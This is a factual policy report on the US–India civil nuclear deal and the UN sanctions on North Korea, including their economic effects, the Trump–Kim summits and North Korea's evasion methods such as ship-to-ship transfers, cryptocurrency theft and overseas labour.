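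The energy case for the deal looks weak so far. Critics argued in 2005 that nuclear power, then 2.7 percent of India's generating capacity, was a poor way to meet the country's energy needs. By 2025 nuclear power's share of capacity had fallen to about 2 percent, because India had built coal, solar and wind plants much faster.

### Did foreign uranium help India build bombs?

The critics' most concrete charge was that running power stations on imported fuel would let India save its own uranium for bombs. India did not mine enough for both its power stations and its weapons. In December 2005 K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, recommended that India classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, fuel them from abroad and keep its own uranium for making weapons-grade plutonium.

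Supplying India with nuclear fuel also raised a legal problem, because Article I of the NPT forbids the United States to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. The Bush administration replied that India already had enough uranium to enlarge its arsenal, that it practised restraint, and that there was no evidence it planned to use the uranium it saved by importing fuel for weapons. Kerr notes that none of this refutes the point that imports leave more domestic uranium available. The treaty's negotiators had recognised in the 1960s that a country outside it could import inspected fuel and save its own. Congress accepted this loophole because it wanted to keep supplying Japan and West Germany, which had not yet joined.

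By a rough estimate, switching one of India's standard 220-megawatt power reactors to imported fuel would free enough domestic uranium for six or more warheads a year. Such a reactor burns 30 to 40 tonnes of uranium a year. A reactor run to make weapons-grade plutonium yields a little under one kilogram from each tonne of natural uranium, and a simple warhead needs about four or five kilograms of plutonium, so each warhead takes about five tonnes of uranium.

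However, India also needs a reactor to turn the saved uranium into plutonium. Its main one is Dhruva, a research reactor near Mumbai that each year uses only about 30 tonnes of uranium and makes enough plutonium for about five warheads. An older one shut down at the end of 2010. To use much more uranium for weapons, India would have to build another military reactor or run some of its eight uninspected power reactors in a wasteful way that suits bomb-making. There is no public evidence that it has done so on any scale.

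Outside analysts put the Indian arsenal at about 60 to 70 warheads in 2008. It reached 180 by early 2025, an increase of roughly seven a year. The deal probably did not cause this growth, since the Dhruva reactor and the plutonium India had already stored could account for most of it, and Pakistan's arsenal grew at almost the same rate without any access to the uranium market. But the deal spared India a choice between electricity and weapons, and the United States obtained no limit on the arsenal in return.

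### Closer to the rules?

Supporters said the deal would bring India into the "nonproliferation mainstream". India has done nearly everything it specifically promised. By the end of 2014 it had put the last of the 14 reactors under inspection and brought its Additional Protocol into force. Its export controls follow the NSG's lists, and it has had no equivalent of the Khan network, although the United States penalised several Indian scientists and chemical companies in 2004–06 over dealings with Iran.

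Congress wanted India's help most on Iran. India voted with the United States at the IAEA in September 2005 and again in February 2006, when the board reported Iran to the Security Council. Days before the second vote, the American ambassador, David Mulford, warned that Congress would kill the nuclear deal if India did not vote against Iran. This is one of the few cases in which the prospect of relief seems to have changed an Indian decision, though Indian officials denied any connection. India still supported Iran's right to a civilian nuclear programme. The Senate tried to make India's cooperation on Iran a condition of the deal, but this ended up as a requirement for a report.

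Other countries objected that the exemption was unfair. Members of the NPT had given up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear trade, and their conferences in 1995 and 2000 had endorsed the principle that countries outside the treaty should not get the same help. Ashton Carter, a Harvard professor who later became defence secretary, told senators in 2005 that India had won "de-facto recognition of its nuclear weapons status", but ElBaradei called the deal neutral on that question and thought it better to have more Indian plants under inspection. No country has left the NPT because of the exemption, but Washington found it harder to persuade the treaty's non-nuclear members to accept further limits.

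The strategic argument was that a richer, friendlier India would help balance China, and the administration got much of what it wanted. American defence trade with India rose from almost nothing in 2008 to more than $20 billion by 2020, and the two countries now hold regular naval exercises with Japan and Australia. But India has remained independent. It buys Russian arms and oil, and the United States imposed a 50 percent tariff in August 2025 partly because of the oil. The nuclear deal removed an old grievance, but Indian fears of China, especially after the deadly border clash of 2020, would probably have pushed India and the United States together anyway.

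### China sells reactors to Pakistan

Pakistan asked for a similar exemption, and the United States refused because of Khan. China had preferred general NSG criteria, which Pakistan might one day meet, to an exception for India alone. After 2008, China supplied Pakistan without asking the group for an exemption.

China had sold Pakistan two reactors at Chashma, in Punjab, before it joined the NSG in 2004. It then agreed to build two more there, claiming that an earlier contract covered them. It later built two much larger ones near Karachi, and construction of a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024. All are under IAEA inspection, as are the reactors sold to India. By the end of 2025 China had finished four reactors in Pakistan that it had agreed to build after joining the NSG, but none of the reactors that foreign companies had sold India under the exemption was yet producing power.

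Kerr's report had warned that the deal could prompt China to justify nuclear sales to Pakistan. China's long nuclear relationship with Pakistan suggests that it would have wanted to make these sales anyway, but the exemption made them harder for the United States to oppose. Washington had just changed the rules for India, a friendly country, and its protests were mild. Pakistan also cited the exemption as a reason for blocking talks on a fissile material treaty, which India had promised to support.

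### India's bid to join the NSG

In 2008 India agreed to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, although it had no vote on them. The group's chair consults India about changes, but India cannot object to them. President Obama announced in November 2010 that the United States would support full Indian membership, and the group discussed the question in 2011 and 2012 without reaching a decision.

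India formally applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that new members belong to the NPT, and that the group settle the rules for all countries outside the treaty before considering any one of them. Several other governments also had doubts. India has since joined the three other main export control groups, none of which includes China, but ten years after applying it is still outside the NSG.

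The consensus rule produced opposite results in 2008 and 2016 because the objectors were different. In 2008 they were small countries that depended on good relations with the United States, and they gave way. In 2016 the main objector was China, which had no reason to give way. China may also have seen that India, as a member, could block Pakistan's entry permanently.

### The last restrictions

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department removed three Indian nuclear bodies from the Entity List, where it had placed them in November 1998: the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research and Indian Rare Earths. The Bhabha centre runs the Dhruva reactor, designed India's bombs and still does weapons work. American companies can now deal with it under ordinary export rules, but they are still banned from helping its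 weapons programme.

Two months later the US Energy Department allowed Holtec, an American reactor company, to share the design of a small reactor with three private firms in India. Until then, officials had struggled to agree on assurances that private Indian companies would not pass such technology on.

In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2010 liability act, which had deterred suppliers, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if someone caused the damage intentionally. The new law also lets private Indian companies own and run reactors, which only the state could do before. The government wants 100,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than ten times what India had when the law passed. American firms still have to offer a price that Indian electricity buyers will pay, and none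 has yet started to build a reactor in India.

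## How were the sanctions on North Korea built up, and what did they achieve?

The UN Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea between October 2006 and December 2017 and has repealed none of them. The first mainly targeted weapons and luxury goods. By the last, the Council had banned most of the country's exports and capped its oil imports. These measures cut North Korea's recorded exports by about 90 percent in two years and probably helped bring its leader, Kim Jong Un, to two summits with President Trump. But they did not stop the weapons programme, and North Korea has kept all its warheads and now has about 60, by one widely used estimate.

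### Leaving the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). Inspectors soon suspected that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty, but it suspended the notice in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. In return, a consortium led by the United States was to build it two reactors less suited to bomb-making and supply 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year until they were ready.

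That bargain collapsed in late 2002. American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea denied, and the consortium stopped the oil deliveries in November. North Korea then cut the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors (Kerr, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty immediately, without the required three months' notice. In its statement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2003), it claimed a "special status" because it had only suspended its withdrawal in 1993, which by its reasoning left one day of notice to serve. It also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" at that stage.

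North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought no sanctions. The IAEA reported the country to the Security Council in February 2003, but China and Russia opposed punishment, and the Council only expressed concern. The United States had restricted its own trade with North Korea since 1950 and had little left to withhold. North Korea had been outside the treaty for 45 months when it tested a weapon and the Council imposed sanctions in response.

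### The first test and the first retreat

The most painful American measure of those years came in September 2005, when the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern and proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. The sum was small, but banks elsewhere began to refuse North Korean business because they feared the same treatment. North Korea demanded its money back and boycotted the six-party talks on its nuclear programme, which also included China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

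North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Its yield was probably less than a kiloton, under a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Five days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718. It banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for nuclear and missile programmes, banned sales of luxury goods to the country, and provided for freezing the assets of people and companies that the Council listed. Each government could decide what counted as a luxury. In December President Bush imposed the Glenn Amendment sanctions, which made little difference because North Korea received almost no American aid or credit.

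Four months after the test, the United States was offering relief. In a deal of 13 February 2007, North Korea agreed to close Yongbyon and readmit inspectors in return for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It would get further aid worth 950,000 tonnes of fuel oil for disabling the plants and declaring all its nuclear programmes. Washington also agreed to settle the Banco Delta Asia dispute, but commercial banks were afraid to handle the North Korean money held there. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent it through Russia's central bank to a North Korean account at a Russian bank. North Korea shut the reactor in July.

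More relief followed in 2008. North Korea handed over a declaration in June and blew up the reactor's cooling tower. Bush lifted some trade restrictions, and Congress let him waive the Glenn sanctions so that American money could help pay for dismantling the plants. In October he took North Korea off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. The talks broke down in December because North Korea would not agree to written rules for checking its declaration. The other governments wanted those rules to include taking samples. By then North Korea had received about three-quarters of the promised energy aid.

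The bargain had some success, as the Yongbyon reactor did not run again until 2013. But North Korea extracted more plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel in 2009, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a new enrichment plant. The United States had given up its own penalties, but resolution 1718 had stayed in force, so the Security Council could build on it when North Korea tested again in May 2009.

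### From luxury goods to whole industries

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) lists the ten UN Security Council sanctions resolutions on North Korea. The Council adopted six of them after nuclear tests and four after missile or satellite launches alone.

| What North Korea did | Resolution | Main new measures |
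|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 1718, 14 October 2006 | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
| Second nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | 1874, 12 June 2009 | Ban on all North Korean arms exports; a Panel of Experts to report breaches |
| Satellite launch, December 2012 | 2087, 22 January 2013 | More people and companies listed |
| Third nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | 2094, 7 March 2013 | Limits on banking and on carrying bulk cash |
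| Fourth nuclear test, 6 January 2016 | 2270, 2 March 2016 | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports |
| Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 2321, 30 November 2016 | Annual cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| Missile tests, spring 2017 | 2356, 2 June 2017 | More people and companies listed |
| First intercontinental missile tests, July 2017 | 2371, 5 August 2017 | Ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports; no additional overseas workers |
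| Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 2375, 11 September 2017 | Ban on textile exports; limits on oil |
| Intercontinental missile test, 28 November 2017 | 2397, 22 December 2017 | Ban on food, machinery and other exports; lower oil cap; overseas workers sent home |

For the first ten years the Council aimed its sanctions mainly at the weapons programmes and the ruling elite, but in 2016 it began targeting the whole economy. China, which handled about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade and could have vetoed every resolution, had become more alarmed. The sixth test was probably more than a hundred times as powerful as the first, and the Trump administration was threatening Chinese banks and companies that dealt with North Korea.

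The main limits tightened in steps:

- **Coal.** In March 2016 the Council banned coal exports except those for "livelihood purposes", a loophole that let most of the trade continue. In November it capped them at 7.5 million tonnes or $400.9 million a year, whichever was lower. In August 2017 it banned them completely.
- **Refined oil.** North Korea had imported 4.5 million barrels of petrol, diesel and similar products in 2016, according to a fact sheet reposted by London Korean Links as *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017). In September 2017 the Council set a cap of 2 million barrels a year from January 2018. It cut this to 500,000 in December, before the higher cap had taken effect.
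- **Crude oil.** In December 2017 the Council set a limit of 4 million barrels or 525,000 tonnes a year, according to the United Nations' *2397 (2017)* (2017).
- **Workers abroad.** The Council first barred additional workers, then new work permits, and finally told governments to send the workers home within 24 months, by December 2019.

The crude oil limit roughly matched what North Korea was already getting, most of it through a pipeline from China. Cutting that supply would have hurt North Korea most, but China would not risk a collapse on its border. The law firm Steptoe noted in a memo that resolution 2375 stopped short of steps likely to cause an early crisis on the peninsula.

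The UN Security Council has imposed no new sanctions since December 2017. China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution in May 2022, after North Korea had resumed testing long-range missiles.

### What the sanctions did to trade and output

Every figure for North Korea's economy is an outsider's estimate. The country has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates the North's output partly from intelligence reports and values it at South Korean prices. Some specialists think the results are too optimistic. Trade figures come mostly from the customs records of North Korea's trading partners, so they miss smuggling.

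The table uses the Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018* (2019) and *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2020* (2021). The later trade figures come from South Korea's trade promotion agency, as reported in Asia Economy's *North Korea's Exports Hit Five-Year High Last Year at $360 Million* (2025) and The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026).

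| Year | Change in GDP | Exports ($ billion) | Imports ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.9% | 2.82 | 3.71 |
| 2017 | −3.5% | 1.77 | 3.78 |
| 2018 | −4.1% | 0.24 | 2.60 |
| 2019 | +0.4% | 0.28 | 2.97 |
| 2020 | −4.5% | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 2024 | +3.7% | 0.36 | 2.34 |
| 2025 | +3.5% | 0.47 | 2.66 |

North Korea's economy shrank by 4.1 percent in 2018, its worst year since 1997, near the end of a famine. Mining shrank by 17.8 percent and heavy industry by 12.4 percent, as one would expect after a ban on coal, metals and machinery. Farm output also fell, partly because of drought, so the sanctions do not explain the whole decline.

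Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, tried to isolate the effect of the 2016 and 2017 sanctions by comparing places inside North Korea. They used the number of times state newspapers mentioned factories in each of 174 counties to estimate which industries the county had. They calculated how much of each county's industry the bans affected, and compared satellite images of its lights at night in 2013 and 2019. For every additional ten percentage points of a county's industry that the export bans affected, its light fell by about 3 percent relative to other counties.

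They estimated output from light using the relationship between the two in similar Chinese counties, then fed the results into a model of how North Korean regions trade with each other and the outside world. In the model, the sanctions reduced manufacturing output by 12.9 percent and real income, which is adjusted for prices, by 15.3 percent. Market data also show that prices of goods whose import the Council had banned rose by 38 percent on average, though not in Pyongyang, where the government may have directed scarce supplies to the elite.

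These estimates are uncertain because newspaper mentions are a rough guide to a factory's size, and the evidence on banned imports of parts and machinery depends on the comparison's starting year. If the government subsidised the industries that lost those imports, the fall in output would be 9.6 percent. But the Bank of Korea's yearly figures, which use different data, imply that manufacturing shrank by about 16 percent between 2016 and 2019. Together, the two methods suggest that the country lost between a tenth and a sixth of its manufacturing output.

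The damage may also have reached the capital, judging by its light at night. *International Isolation and Regional Inequality*, a study of earlier sanctions, found that Pyongyang and the trading towns near China grew brighter relative to other places as sanctions increased. But *Are economic sanctions against north korea effective?*, which compares 25 cities up to 2019, found that growth in night light slowed from 2016 in Pyongyang and the border cities too.

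### The sealed border

North Korea closed its borders early in 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and its trade fell by 73 percent that year, more than in any other year of sanctions. Between 2016 and 2018 the sanctions had cut exports by about $2.6 billion and imports by $1.1 billion. In 2020 the closure cut imports by $2.2 billion but exports by only $0.2 billion, because few exports remained after the sanctions.

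Imports have since recovered to about their 2018 level, but exports in 2025 were about a quarter of their 2017 level and a sixth of their 2016 level. This lasting fall in exports is the clearest sign of the sanctions' effect. North Korea bought $2.19 billion more than it sold in 2025, and the published figures do not show how it paid for the difference. It has income from arms sales to Russia, cybercrime and smuggling, which trade statistics do not capture. The National Committee on North Korea's *China-DPRK Trade* adds foreign investment, aid and hidden reserves as possible sources, and describes these activities as an "informational black hole".

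The economy as a whole has done better than its official exports. A Bank of Korea official said output had passed its 2017 level by 2025 and credited cooperation with Russia, trade with China and state construction projects, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). But output had already fallen in 2017, and combining the bank's annual growth rates leaves 2025 output about 2 percent below its 2016 level. Because of the sanctions and the pandemic, North Korea went roughly nine years without net growth, but by 2025 its economy was growing even though every UN sanction remained in force.

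The oil cap has restricted North Korea's imports less than it was meant to. The UN's experts found that the country exceeded the cap every year from 2018. In 2025 it imported more than seven times the permitted amount of refined oil, according to South Korean intelligence cited by a lawmaker in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). That would be more than 3.5 million barrels, over three-quarters of what it imported in 2016.

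### Singapore

In April 2018, four months after the last resolution, Kim Jong Un announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests. In May he released three American prisoners and had the tunnels at the nuclear test site blown up in front of foreign journalists. On 12 June he met Trump in Singapore, the first meeting between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader.

In their short joint statement, the two countries promised to build new relations and a lasting peace, and to recover the remains of soldiers from the Korean War. North Korea also committed to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", but the statement did not define denuclearization or include a timetable or a way to verify it. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea but kept the sanctions in place.

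Kim may have stopped testing because he had what he needed, as India did in May 1998. In November 2017 he had declared his nuclear force complete, after testing a missile that could probably reach the American mainland. The sanctions may also have helped bring him to negotiate, since the harshest of them had just begun, and his demands at the next summit suggest that they mattered to him.

### Why Hanoi failed

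Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019 and left without an agreement. Trump told reporters that North Korea had wanted all the sanctions lifted. That night its foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, replied that it had asked for relief from only the five resolutions of 2016 and 2017 that hurt civilians. In return, he said, North Korea had offered to dismantle all the plutonium and uranium facilities at Yongbyon, with American experts watching, and to put its halt to tests in writing.

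The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The five resolutions were 2270, 2321, 2371, 2375 and 2397, the ones Kim and colleagues studied. By their figures, the Council had restricted none of North Korea's ordinary trade before the first of these and almost 60 percent of it after the last. Lifting all five would have left the arms embargo in place but removed nearly all the economic pressure.

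American officials argued that this was a bad trade. North Korea would have kept its warheads, its missiles and at least one enrichment plant elsewhere, and the United States would have had little left to offer for them. The money would also have helped pay for more weapons. Officials also complained that North Korea had never made clear which parts of Yongbyon it meant to give up.

Critics of the American position blame Trump more. He had given Kim a paper asking him to give up all of North Korea's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, which no country in its position would do in one step. Yongbyon was North Korea's only known source of plutonium and also made enriched uranium, so closing it would have slowed the arsenal's growth. In return, Trump could have offered relief from some of the resolutions, perhaps with a clause to restore them if North Korea cheated. There is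 little evidence that either side seriously explored a smaller exchange before Trump left.

Poor preparation by the governments was also partly to blame. Kim's negotiators had little authority to discuss nuclear weapons before the summit, so the leaders took up the central question without a draft agreement. Each seems to have expected the other to concede in person.

A more pessimistic reading is that Kim never meant to disarm, only to trade an ageing site for as much sanctions relief as he could get. North Korea's conduct since then fits this reading, but it does not show that a smaller deal was impossible, because limiting an arsenal is a more modest aim than removing it. Officials met once more, in Sweden that October, and the talks broke down within a day. North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022. It has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017, the one gain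 from 2018 that has lasted. Trump said in August 2026 that he expected to meet Kim again later in the year.

### How many weapons

In early 2003 the CIA estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two weapons. At the start of 2018, when the heaviest sanctions were just beginning, outside analysts estimated that it had 10 to 20 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) now puts the number at about 60, up from 50 a year earlier, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* (2026). SIPRI also estimates that the country has material for at least 30 more.

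Other recent figures range widely:

- Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke of "a few dozen" warheads in April 2026, as Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026) records.
- Trump gave the number as 57 in August.
- A day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, gave a range of 80 to 120, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). He later explained that it came from private research organisations and that the military could not confirm it.

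Much of the disagreement may be over whether to count only assembled warheads or also the material for more. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has 60 assembled warheads and material for 30 more, and the total of 90 falls within the South Korean range. All these figures depend on guesses about how much uranium the country has enriched at plants that no inspector has entered.

Nobody can say how large the arsenal would be without sanctions. North Korea mines its own uranium and makes its own bomb material, so the trade bans could slow the programme only by cutting off money and imported parts. Production has continued to expand, and in June 2026, according to Security Council Report, North Korea unveiled another plant for making weapons material, which South Korea believes enriches uranium. North Korea has also developed solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which need less preparation before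 launch and are harder to destroy on the ground. It first tested one in 2023, more than five years after the Council's last round of sanctions.

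## How does North Korea get round the sanctions?

North Korea moves banned oil and coal between ships at sea, steals cryptocurrency, sends workers abroad under false pretences, and supplies Russia with shells and soldiers. Much of this passes through China and Russia, which both voted for every UN sanctions resolution against North Korea. In 2025 the thefts and the workers' wages together came to roughly $2.5 billion, more than five times North Korea's recorded exports.

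Many of the estimates come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Eleven countries that support the sanctions, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set it up after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's Panel of Experts. Unlike the Panel, the MSMT has no Chinese or Russian members, and according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some Council members seem to think it lacks the authority of a UN body.

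North Korea rejects all the MSMT's findings. In January 2026 its UN mission called the cyber accusations an invented story (tportal, *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*), and in September it called the team a "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). The MSMT relies heavily on unpublished intelligence from its member governments. Its firmest findings are those outsiders can check against satellite images, public records of cryptocurrency payments or wreckage in Ukraine.

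### Ships that meet at sea

In a ship-to-ship transfer, a foreign tanker meets a North Korean one away from port and pumps its oil across. The oil reaches North Korea without passing through a foreign harbour where customs officers would record it. Coal goes the other way, from North Korean ships to vessels waiting off the Chinese coast. The crews often switch off the transponders that broadcast a ship's identity and position. The Security Council banned these transfers in September 2017.

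Researchers counted 91 suspected transfers in 2025, the most in 11 years, according to *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark* (Lloyd's List). They also counted 25 foreign port calls by sanctioned ships linked to North Korea, up from four in 2019, although the fleet had barely grown. The port calls are stronger evidence because a ship can use a foreign port only if somebody there lets it in, while transfers are inferred and better satellite coverage finds more of them. The researchers blame Russia for dismantling UN oversight. When the United States asked the Council's sanctions committee in December 2025 to blacklist seven more ships, China and Russia apparently put the request on hold until June 2026.

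Some North Korean tankers sail to Russia and load oil there. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, and the BBC used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to one terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October 2024. They estimated that the tankers took away more than a million barrels, over twice the limit for the whole year. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, governments told the UN about deliveries equal to only about 60 percent of the limit for 2024. The number of visits is fairly certain, but the volume depends on how full the tankers were.

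Coal now earns North Korea little. The Korea Times reported in 2026 that the country had exported 1.5 million tonnes in 2025. In 2016 it sold China more than 22 million. At the price of about $53 a tonne implied by the Council's 2016 cap on coal exports, the 2025 exports would have been worth about $80 million, though smugglers usually have to sell at a discount.

### Stolen cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send to each other without a bank. North Korean hackers steal it from exchanges, which are companies that hold large amounts of it for their customers. Every payment appears in a public ledger, so investigators can usually establish how much was stolen, but proving who took it is harder. They look for software, methods and accounts they have seen in earlier thefts, and they may also have secret intelligence.

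The MSMT put North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts in 2024 at $1.19 billion, counting only those its members could attribute to the country with a high degree of certainty (MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025)). Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the total at $1.34 billion from 47 thefts, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). From January to September 2025 the MSMT counted at least $1.65 billion, of which $1.4 billion came from one exchange, Bybit. The US State Department later added $400 million, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026)). Chainalysis reached almost the same total.

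The first half of 2026 was quieter. TRM Labs, another tracing company, attributed $643 million to North Korea, $577 million of it from two thefts. Then on 29 October hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. It was probably the biggest cryptocurrency theft ever. According to Binance's first account, reported in Mint's *‘Absurd rhetoric and nothing new’* (2026), they got in through an engineer who thought he was applying for a job. After an interview with a supposed chief executive, he downloaded an "assignment" on his work laptop. Investigators believe it contained malicious code.

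TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the Binance theft, puts North Korea's crypto thefts in 2026 at $7.4 billion, more than half of what the company has attributed to the country since 2017. Elliptic, a competitor, estimates $7.6 billion. The FBI blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it had also blamed for the Bybit theft. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) notes that two tracing companies had named the group within a day of the attack.

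President Trump was less sure, telling reporters on the day of the FBI's announcement, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "absurd rhetoric". It was the first time she had personally answered a charge of cybercrime, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kim Yo-jong rejects U.S. hacking allegations but leaves door open to dialogue*. The FBI and the tracing companies may have shared information, so their agreement does not amount to several independent findings, but nobody has publicly offered a better suspect.

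### From Bybit to spendable money

The Bybit theft shows how much work hackers still have to do after they steal the money. In February 2025 the hackers tampered with software that Bybit used to approve transfers, so its staff authorised what looked like a routine payment but sent the money to the hackers. Most of it was ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency after bitcoin.

Anyone could now watch the thieves' fortune on the public ledger. Issuers can freeze some digital tokens, including stablecoins, which companies keep at a value of one dollar. Nobody can freeze ether or bitcoin in that way. So the thieves first swapped whatever was easy to freeze for assets that were not, using automated services that do not ask for a name.

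The hackers then had to make the stolen cryptocurrency hard to trace. HEAL Security's *North Korean Hackers Evade UN Sanctions* summarises the methods that the MSMT describes. "Mixing" services pool many people's coins and pay out different ones, which makes it hard to match deposits to withdrawals. "Bridges" move value from one cryptocurrency's ledger to another. With the Bybit money, the thieves repeated these steps several times and used obscure ledgers that tracing companies barely covered, according to Elliptic's account in PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026).

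The last step is to sell the coins for ordinary money. North Korea mostly uses private brokers, many of them Chinese, who buy large sums outside the exchanges and pay in cash or through bank accounts. The MSMT found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or computer work. It also found helpers in Russia, Argentina, Cambodia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The MSMT reports that North Korean officials have sometimes skipped this step and used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and copper, which goes into ammunition.

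Nobody outside North Korea knows how much of the $1.4 billion it was able to spend. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators had frozen less than 4 percent of the money and lost track of about 28 percent. They could still follow the rest but could not seize it. The brokers would have taken a cut, and the value of what was left changed with the price of cryptocurrency.

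The response to the Binance theft was much faster. Stablecoin issuers and the managers of one ledger froze nearly $2.7 billion, according to TRM Labs. The thieves still held $2.4 billion that no issuer could freeze. If they keep a quarter of that, they will have more than North Korea's recorded exports earned in 2025.

### Workers under false names

Thousands of North Koreans earn wages abroad, although the Council told every country to send them home by December 2019. The best paid are programmers, who apply for remote work with foreign companies under invented or borrowed identities and collect their pay through payment services, cryptocurrency or a helper's bank account. Helpers in Japan, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and the United States have found jobs for these workers and passed on their earnings.

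North Korean animators have also worked on projects for American and Japanese companies, including Amazon, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). Amazon said it had never hired them directly and that a studio it used had hired the subcontractors.

The MSMT estimates that these computer workers typically earn between $3,500 and $10,000 a month, and that 1,000 to 1,500 of them are in China. The group in China would therefore earn between $42 million and $180 million a year, which is small beside the thefts. But some of the workers also help with the thefts. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, published by 38 North, a research programme on North Korea, describes how workers probably stole $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables in 2024 and then struggled to move it. 38 North argues that such clumsiness sets most of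 them apart from the professional hackers. It also criticises the MSMT for listing many laundering tricks without showing how they fit together, which leaves governments unsure where to intervene.

Far more North Koreans do manual work. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 labourers are working in at least 17 countries and earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The upper figure for labourers is less precise than it looks, because the estimate for China alone runs from 20,000 to 70,000. The government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages, and some labourers end up in debt to it.

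Russia pays North Korean workers better than China does and is taking more of them, with 15,000 to 30,000 there at the end of 2025. The MSMT says that the Russian government brings some in on student visas to disguise them, and that others build military drones in a factory in Tatarstan. China sent 10,000 to 20,000 workers home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

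### Shells and soldiers for Russia

Since September 2023 North Korea has sold weapons to Russia for its war in Ukraine, which breaks the UN arms embargo. The first shipments went by rail. When Russia wanted more shells, Russian cargo ships began to collect them, often with tracking systems off for months and no recorded insurance.

One government in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimates that North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets in 2024. The Open Source Centre estimates 4.2 million to 5.8 million for a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025, but it counted only the two most common calibres, which may explain part of the gap. Even by the lower estimate, North Korea has become one of Russia's main suppliers of ammunition.

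Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and found Korean lettering and distinctive North Korean parts. One missile carried the number 113, which probably stands for 2024 in North Korea's calendar and would mean the missile was used within months of being made. The wreckage also contained recently made foreign electronics. North Korea can evidently still buy such parts through distributors in other countries, despite 20 years of bans on supplying its missile programme.

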